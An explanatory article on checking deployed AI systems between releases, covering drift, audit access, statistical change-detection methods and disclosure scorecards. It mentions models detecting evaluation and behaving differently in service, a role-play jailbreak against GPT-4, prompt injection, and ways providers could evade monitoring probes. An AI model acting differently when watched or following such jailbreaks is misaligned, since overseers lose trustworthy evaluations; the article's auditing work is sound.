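# Checking deployed AI systems between releases

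## What can change after release, and what checking it involves

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release and publish the results, often in a document called a system card or model card. The product then stays in service for months or years, while the company retrains the model, rewrites its instructions, adjusts the filters around it and connects it to other software. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system while people are using it. Developers, their business customers, regulators and outside researchers all do some of it, with very different amounts of access.

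In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sums up that work and describes best practices, validated methods and even the common terminology as "nascent". It also explains why tests before release are not enough. Controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and a model's outputs typically vary from run to run, so the same question can get different answers. A test therefore samples the system's behaviour and can miss things even when nothing has changed.

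### The three layers of a deployed system

A question typed into a chatbot passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the main model. One chooses which of several models should answer (routing). Another puts a system prompt, the company's standing instructions, in front of the question and may add documents it has looked up (retrieval). A safety classifier, usually a smaller model, scans the text for forbidden content. The main model then writes an answer, perhaps after calling a tool such as a web search, and a classifier may scan that answer before the user sees it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a company can make to this system into three layers.

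Changes at the model layer alter the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, and it can alter behaviour unrelated to those examples. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. This rounding is probably harmless for most questions, but it can change some answers. A model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from several candidates according to their probability. When two candidates are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

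Changes at the system layer do not alter the model's weights. A company can reword the system prompt, make the classifier stricter, switch the documents used for retrieval or give the model a new tool. It can also move the routing threshold so that more questions go to a cheaper model, which may give a user a weaker answer even though no model has changed.

The surface is how a user accesses the system. The same model name can refer to both a consumer chatbot and an API, the programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The chatbot may have a long system prompt and extra filters that the API lacks. Most researchers test through the API because it is easy to automate, so they may learn less about the chatbot than the shared name suggests.

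A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a stable public name that the company can point at different snapshots over time. Calling a snapshot pins the model layer, but the company can still change the classifier or the routing in front of it. Abraham and Bucknall's title refers to silent updates, which are changes that affect a system's behaviour and that the company does not disclose against a named version and date. Drift is any change in a system's measured behaviour over time, whatever the cause. An announced update can produce drift, and a silent one can go unnoticed because nobody measured the behaviour it affected. To know that a published evaluation describes the system now in service, an outsider needs a chain of custody, which is a link between the two that can be checked externally. Abraham and Bucknall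 found no complete chain at any of the nine developers they examined.

### Why a release evaluation goes out of date

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the grounds on which a company should update the safety report for a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The code is voluntary, and the Commission says this chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The list is still useful because it separates causes that people tend to confuse when they call an evaluation "old".

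One cause is that the company changed the system. The code mentions further training, access to additional tools and more computing power while the model works on an answer. The code applies to models, not whole systems, but its preamble (online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) also calls on companies to take account of the surrounding software, because that software affects how well the safeguards work.

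A second cause is change outside the system. Its users change, other companies build it into products its developer never tested, or conditions in the world change. *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the think tank TRENDS Research, gives the example of a credit-scoring model trained on financial behaviour from before the Covid pandemic. Afterwards, its scores would still follow correctly from its training but would be wrong about the economy. The paper calls this data drift. The term refers to a change in the inputs, so data drift can occur without drift in the sense defined above. The model can give the same answers to the same questions even though those answers are no longer good.

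The remaining cause is new knowledge. The code includes here serious incidents and near misses, better evaluation methods, and anything that undermines the "external validity" of the old tests, which is the degree to which their results carry over to behaviour outside the test. Suppose that in June someone publishes a wording that gets past the refusals of a snapshot from January. The snapshot already had that weakness in January. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service. If a given model does, its release results were already misleading when they came out.

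These causes require different checks. Repeating the January tests is a sensible response to a changed system. It won't detect problems caused by changed use, because an unchanged system will give the same results, within chance, on the same tests. It also won't reveal a weakness that those tests missed the first time. A complete record of every change the company made would miss both kinds of problem too.

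### Verification, validation, evaluation and monitoring

Verification means checking, with evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement or that a claim about it is true. If the requirement is that an assistant must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers can send it such requests in many wordings and count the refusals. Validation means checking whether the system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. A hospital assistant might meet every written requirement and still mislead nurses because the people who wrote the requirements didn't consider the abbreviations nurses use. It would pass verification but fail validation, and more careful testing against the same requirements would not reveal the problem.

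An evaluation is a structured test, or set of tests, that measures what a system can do or tends to do. It can serve either purpose and take place before or after release. Monitoring is the broadest of the four terms. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement, continuous or not, once a system is at least partly in operation.

The paper divides monitoring into six kinds according to the question each answers: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system interact, whether the system resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. The paper describes this division as rough, but it helps avoid the common mistake of treating evidence on one question as evidence on another. For example, a dashboard showing that every server responds within half a second is good evidence that the service is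 up, but it would look the same if the answers had become much worse that morning.

### Where the evidence comes from

Outputs are the easiest evidence to get. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It also says that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong for a system with several interfaces. The guarantee covers the interface the tester queried, on the day of the test, and extends to another interface, such as a chatbot, only if both run the same stack.

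*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving testers more access. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the test questions can also patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And if a dangerous request fails, a tester who sees only outputs cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter caught it. This matters a good deal if the company later replaces the filter.

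Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word it might have written. White-box access is full access to the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs), along with the ability to fine-tune the model. Testers can then search for weaknesses mathematically instead of by guesswork, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for what auditors learn from source code, training data, internal test results and other documents. Interviews with staff also belong in this category. From documents and staff, auditors can learn what the company changed and why, which they can't establish with certainty by querying the model. However, these sources describe the system the company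 believes it is running, which may differ from the one it is actually running.

Logs, the stored records of what a system received, produced and did, differ from all of these because they concern the past. While a tester examines how the system would respond to a given request, an investigator can use logs to find out what it did on a particular day, provided that the company kept the right records and is allowed to share them. Companies are often not allowed to. Rao and colleagues point to personal data in activity logs and to privacy promises that companies have made to their business customers.

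This evidence can't settle whether a system is performing acceptably until someone has stated what counts as a pass. If an assistant used to refuse 4 in 100 harmless medical questions and now refuses 9, its behaviour has drifted. Whether that drift is a fault depends on how many such refusals the company or its regulator had decided to accept, and on what users gained in exchange. Evaluation criteria are the behaviours, measures and thresholds that determine whether a system passes or fails, and few exist for deployed systems. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".

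### An invented case: one assistant from January to April

A hypothetical company releases a general-purpose assistant in January that has no tools and can only write text. Before release, testers run four tests of 100 questions each, and the company sets the pass marks in advance.

| January test | What the testers ran | Result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | Model alone | 61 correct | At most 70 |
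| Factual accuracy | Model with system prompt | 92 correct | At least 90 |
| Dangerous requests | Whole system | 97 refused or blocked | At least 95 |
| Harmless medical questions | Whole system | 4 refused | At most 5 |

In February the company rewrites the system prompt to make the answers shorter and warmer. The chemistry finding still holds, because that test didn't involve the prompt and the weights haven't changed. The company can confirm that the weights are the same by computing a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The testers repeat the other three tests, which used the old prompt, because a shorter answer may drop the qualification that made it correct, and a warmer tone may soften a needed refusal or make an unnecessary one less likely. This time the system answers 91 questions correctly, stops 96 dangerous requests and refuses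 4 harmless questions. All three results pass and replace January's figures.

The margin on dangerous requests is thin, though. If the assistant stopped only 94% of them over the long run, it would still score 96 or better on a test of this size more than a quarter of the time. With a pass mark of 95, a careful company would want a longer test.

In March, the company adds a new safety classifier, built to catch requests for weapons in coded language. The chemistry finding still stands, and so does February's accuracy figure, because the testers obtained it without the classifier and nobody has changed the prompt since. Both whole-system tests need repeating, including the one on harmless questions, even though the company didn't intend to affect those. The new classifier stops 99 dangerous requests but refuses 9 harmless medical questions. The result fails because the company's pass mark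 covers harmless questions as well as dangerous requests. The company loosens the classifier slightly and tests again, and the figures change to 98 and 5.

An outside tester with black-box access would have had to repeat the accuracy test in March, because only someone who can run the model with the classifier switched off knows that the two are separate.

In April the company gives the assistant a tool for reading web pages and sending email. The weights haven't changed since January, and the model still gets 61 of the chemistry questions right from memory. But the company had treated that score as the upper limit on the hazardous knowledge the assistant could offer, and an assistant that can look things up may go well past it. The company needs to rerun that test with the tool switched on. It also needs to rerun the other three, because the model can use the tool only if its prompt describes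 it, so the prompt has changed again.

Most of the work in April is on new tests rather than repeating old ones. The January evaluation did not cover actions because the assistant could not take any. The company now has to find out whether the assistant sends email only when the user has asked for it, and whether it follows instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The company also has to find out whether the classifier it built to read conversations examines outgoing email at all. It has to set pass marks for the new tests before running them.

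The company can work through all this because it has the list of changes. A customer who calls the assistant by its alias has seen the same name since January and, without the list, can only compare answers from different months and try to judge whether they differ by more than chance.

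## Detecting changes from outside: from the 2023 GPT-4 study to hourly tracking

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had got worse since its release in March. That summer, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, both available through OpenAI's API, and did the same for the older GPT-3.5. It is the best-known early attempt to detect changes by comparing a model's answers from different months. Because the snapshots had separate identifiers, the study measured how much a customer's results could change when moving from one snapshot to the next, not the effect of a silent update.

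### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The first version of the paper covered four tasks: recognising prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. This was the result that made the news, and headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

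The revised version has eight tasks, and its prime test includes 500 composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors) alongside the 500 primes. The researchers left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to a low 0.1. These are GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks:

| Task | What counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
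| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey, 1,506 questions | Direct answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several lookups | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| 50 easy programming problems | Code ran as delivered and passed | 52.0% | 10.0% |
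| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, the visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. For example, its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

An overall score can understate how much a model's answers have changed. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

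Some of the answers would have changed anyway, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey by running each snapshot twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between March and June, 27% of the model's opinions changed, well above either figure.

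*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several later drift studies and finds that none states its resolution, meaning the smallest change it could detect. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Without a stated resolution, it is hard to judge how much of that difference could be due to chance.

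### A changed score need not be a changed ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the original prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the snapshots on 500 composites, each the product of two primes above 30. The March snapshot nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June snapshot nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither snapshot could test for primes and that only the default guess had flipped.

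The revised figure of 84.0% for March is weaker evidence of a real ability than it seems, because a model could reach it by checking only the last digit of each number. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get all the primes and two-thirds of the composites right, for a score of 84%. This doesn't prove that the March snapshot worked that way, though Chen and colleagues did find that it correctly identified numbers divisible by 2 or 5. They also found a reply that wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The June score of 51.1% requires no ability to recognize primes, because that snapshot called 98.7% of the numbers composite.

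The code result had a different problem. The June snapshot wrapped its programs in extra quotation marks, probably to display them neatly in a chat window, but the marks stopped the programs from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code was correct. In the revised version, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the programs again. With that text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, whereas under the original measure June had done much worse than March.

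Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by separating capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which a company doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. In slides from October 2023, they list prompt sensitivity as a general problem in evaluation, since a test result may reflect the wording of the prompt instead of anything intrinsic to the model.

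A change in behaviour can still cause harm. A customer whose software ran GPT-4's code without editing it would have seen most of it fail in June, even though the programs inside the quotation marks had improved. For safety tests, behaviour is often what the tester wants to measure. Chen and colleagues also put the sensitive questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, in this case by telling it to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. The June snapshot may well have kept the knowledge needed to answer the rest, which would matter to somebody writing a better jailbreak, but it was more resistant to this one.

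### Asking only whether the outputs differ

Later researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system, rather than whether a model got better or worse. In this hypothesis test, the null hypothesis is that the system produces each possible answer with the same probability as before, and the alternative is that at least some of those probabilities have changed.

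The tester collects a reference set of answers and later a second set, then computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the two sets become less alike. This number can be above zero even when the system hasn't changed, so the tester has to know how large it gets by chance. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random into two new groups and computes the statistic again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 4 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.004, and a tester who has chosen a cutoff of 0.01 would report a change.

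The cutoff sets the false-alarm rate, the share of tests that report a change when there is none. The power of a test is the share of real changes it catches. A test with low power usually finds nothing even when there is a change, so "no change detected" means little unless the power is known.

The choice of reference determines what is being tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates two questions that a customer might have about an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a particular model. To check whether the endpoint serves model A or model B, the customer can use a reference from a trusted copy of the model. To check whether an endpoint with an unchanged label still has the configuration evaluated last month, the customer needs a reference taken from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

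### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole passages of text. The method needs only black-box access to the endpoint and a reference to compare it with.

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and to the endpoint, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token (the piece of text a model writes at each step). This count is the kernel, a measure of similarity between two answers.
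3. The tester averages the similarity within the reference answers, within the endpoint's answers, and between the two groups. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
4. Shuffled groups, or fresh samples from the reference, show how large that distance gets by chance.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two of the endpoint's answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 9. The distance, before scaling, is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two systems were identical, the last average would also be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

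Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text, but it was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. It could also detect fine-tuning, including on code, when all the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This supports the idea that a tester can notice a change without guessing its purpose.

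In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four of Meta's Llama models. Llama is open-weight, meaning Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run a reference copy. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a commonly accepted half-precision version. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints run by Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the companies saw nothing before publication.

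The distance is less useful for judging quality. On a set of programming problems, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

### Log probability tracking

A single audit is cheap at a dollar, but checking hundreds of endpoints every hour would cost hundreds of dollars an hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention an earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

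Chauvin and colleagues' own method needs a form of grey-box access. The API must return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. They found this option on 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. They send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates.

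These log probabilities fluctuate even on an unchanged system, because a server processes many customers' requests in a batch and the make-up of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over many requests. The test statistic is the average absolute change in these averages across the tokens. If three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 yesterday and have −0.9, −0.8 and −3.3 today, the changes are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the statistic is 0.37. When a token drops off the returned list, the method uses the lowest value on that list in its place. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

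To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
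|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

At the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a year of sampling 189 endpoints would cost about $26 with log probability tracking, $27,600 with Model Equality Testing and $62,700 with the algebra questions. Log probability tracking was only slightly more accurate overall than the algebra questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The results broken down by size of change are better evidence for the method, since it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

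Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers, or 0.86 per endpoint-year (one endpoint observed for one year). Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years.

Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which a customer might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights and see that they haven't changed. Part of the imbalance reflects which endpoints the researchers tracked, but probably not all of it. OpenAI and xAI, which were serving their own proprietary models, accounted for 33 endpoints and 9.7 endpoint-years. They had one suspected change, compared with about eight expected at the overall rate.

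The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed or denied a particular change, so all 37 remain suspected.

### The false-alarm problem

Testing 189 endpoints every hour for 120 days means 189 × 24 × 120 tests, or about 544,000. With a cutoff of 0.001, those tests would produce about 544 false alarms even if nothing had changed, and 37 real changes would be hard to pick out among them. The study didn't observe every endpoint for the whole period, but its 42.8 endpoint-years still come to about 375,000 hourly points, which would produce about 375 false alarms.

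Expecting only one false alarm in 544,000 tests would require a stricter cutoff, just under 2 in a million. A permutation test would need more than half a million shuffles to resolve a p-value that small, every hour for every endpoint. A sensitive test would also detect real changes that the customer does not care about, and no cutoff fixes this. For example, the log probabilities may differ slightly in the evening if a provider's servers are busier then.

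Chauvin and colleagues therefore didn't use p-values to flag changes in the live study. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them. They tracked the running mean and standard deviation of the statistic over a window of 100 samples to learn how much that endpoint normally fluctuated. They reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also above 1.0. The first condition reduces false alarms on noisy endpoints, and the second filters out small shifts. A statistic of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

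This threshold makes the method much less sensitive. The live study could easily have missed a single step of fine-tuning, which the method can detect in the laboratory. It probably did miss real changes, and a provider with none on the list may have made small ones. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the 37 reported changes can't be checked without the providers' records. Twelve standard deviations would be an extremely strict threshold if these statistics followed a normal distribution, but they may not.

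*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) handles repeated testing differently. Its system samples 800 very short answers from an endpoint every few hours and compares them with a baseline. It combines the p-values into a running total of evidence rather than judging each comparison separately, using statistics called e-values that allow for repeated looks at the data, and reports a change when the total passes a threshold. This can delay detection. The system caught most of the researchers' deliberate changes at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect that the temperature had moved from 0.7 to 0.6.

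### Testing with output tokens alone

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a cheap method that doesn't need them. It relies on finding border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

A low temperature makes these ties very sensitive to small changes in the model. A model gives each token a raw score, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model moves the scores of two tied tokens apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split between them goes from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e^10,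 or about 22,000 to 1, so the model nearly always writes the same token. The researchers prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit on a tied prompt, for almost any direction of change, and disappears on a prompt with a single clear favourite.

To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. Later it samples each prompt again and looks for a token that appears in only one of the two sets of samples.

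The later sample can be very small, but small samples can cause false alarms. When two tokens are evenly tied and nothing has changed, three new samples will all match a quarter of the time, like three coin tosses, so a check using a single prompt would give a false alarm one time in four. The researchers use five prompts and average the difference between old and new token frequencies across them. If the ties are even and the samples independent, the chance that all five prompts produce three matching tokens is about 1 in 1,000.

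The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered models like those in the earlier study, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best version of Model Equality Testing at that price reached 0.61, and Model Equality Testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them.

Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* also reports running the method on 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. A change counted only if the difference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met that condition. One case had an independent explanation in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that on January 29 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Chauvin acknowledges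 that the company disclosed this change, but customers who hadn't read the changelog would still have been calling the old name and getting another model's answers.

### What a detected change does not tell the tester

All of these methods can show that an endpoint's outputs have changed, but not why. A new set of weights could trigger the same alert as a change in hardware or software. In December 2025 Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the tracking study was probably cosmetic. The tokens' text had changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small edit to the software that converts tokens into text.

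The tests also don't show whether a change matters for safety, and the size of the difference is a poor guide. A hardware switch can alter the reply to the letter "x" without affecting any refusals. A company could also loosen the classifier that blocks questions about weapons without changing the reply to "x", because the classifier had no reason to block that prompt. Similarly, the tests may miss changes to the main model if the system sends easy questions, such as a one-letter prompt, to a cheaper model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their tests as a cheap first step that leads to a fuller investigation. This makes sense for changes the tests detect, but a tester who cares about refusals will have to keep sending dangerous requests on a schedule even when the tests detect nothing.

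A provider might also recognise the probes, since a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour and requests one token is easy to spot. It could then return a stored copy of the old reply or route those requests to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is plausible for a large company, but the damage depends on someone catching it. Providers can also block the probes unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there.

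For this reason, Zhu et al. (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test without recognisable query patterns. The test makes evasion harder, but a provider determined to hide a small change still has the advantage. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites work by Cai and colleagues, who tried output-based tests against providers actively evading them and concluded that software-only methods are unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions.

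## Linking a published evaluation to the model being served: the Silent Updates Scorecard

An outsider who detects a change in a model's outputs usually has to guess at the cause, because companies publish little that would settle it. An August 2026 study by Abraham and Bucknall introduced the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much they do publish. Its 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and related matters. The study applied the scorecard to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. A separate set of four questions covered seven hosts, which run other companies' models on their own servers.

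One author did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and attached a quoted passage to each score. The other author checked whether the passages justified the scores but did not rescore the companies, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed. Where all nine companies scored zero, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result, which makes these zeros among the more reliable findings.

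| What an outsider can find or do | Companies |
|---|---|
| See versioned or dated model identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Read safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Find a documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Look up which snapshot each alias points to now | 2 of 9 |
| Read a safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Match an API response to the evaluation of the model behind it | 0 of 9 |
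| Find a usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| Benchmark the model without a restriction in the terms of service | 3 of 9 |

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The scores measure what the companies disclosed, not how they acted. Meta's API was open only to selected users for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

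### Where the chain breaks for GPT-5

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for several categories of harmful request. An auditor may want to know whether those scores apply to the model being served today.

1. **From the evaluation to a snapshot.** The card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI did not state in the card which dated snapshot produced the scores, so the chain already breaks here.
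2. **From the snapshot to a response.** If the auditor guesses the right snapshot, the API's reply may carry its name. But OpenAI fills in that name itself, and the auditor has no public means of checking that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones OpenAI tested.
3. **From the snapshot to the rules it followed.** OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service. The auditor can't tell which revision applied to the tested system or whether the same one applies now.
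4. **Testing again.** The auditor could repeat the evaluation, but OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems, which may deter some of the people best able to do it.

Anthropic has partly fixed the first link. Since its Claude 4.6 models, its identifiers have referred to fixed snapshots, and it says in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but a customer can't treat it as a measurement of the model being served.

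An alias weakens the first link further. DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded them in its public release notes, so they were not silent updates. But if a researcher reported a result for "deepseek-chat" without a date, readers could not tell which model it described.

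Different hosts can also serve different systems under the same name. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a refusal rate measured on one may not hold on the other. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

Of the six companies counted as restricting benchmarking, only Cohere mentions it outright in its terms. The other five have broader clauses against using the service for competing products, and it is unclear whether these would stop a university from running an audit. Anthropic has enforced such a clause, cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for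 research, auditing or governance.

### Content hashes

The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint of its files, and keeps old versions available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one evaluated.

This is true for someone who can access the files and recompute the hash. A customer who can only send requests still has to trust Replicate to run the package it names. The hash is still useful because it commits the company to a specific package. If a developer printed the hash of its weights in a system card, an inspector with access to the servers could later compare the two without relying on version names. The comparison would cover only what the developer had hashed, so a hash of the weights would stay the same if someone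 rewrote the system prompt or switched off a filter.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer installed. A remote customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this a promising way to prove that a provider is running the model it advertises, with less overhead than purely cryptographic methods. It requires particular hardware and a provider willing to use it, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

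Attestation could link a published hash to the model being served. If the evaluators publish the hash of what they tested, and the chip attests to the same hash while serving customers, an outsider can confirm the match without seeing the weights. The proof covers only what runs inside the sealed environment, so a company could seal the main model but leave the router and the classifiers outside and change them freely.

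A signed receipt can show who issued an answer, but not which weights produced it. *AEX* (2026) proposes that APIs sign a record linking each request to its response, and that intermediaries declare any rewriting they do. A customer who buys access through a reseller could then detect undeclared tampering. This would help in research, where one audit cited in the paper found 17 unofficial copies of company APIs in use across 187 papers.

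### Checking that an output came from given weights

Checking an answer by running the same model on the same prompt often fails even when everyone is honest, because rounding varies with the chip and with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

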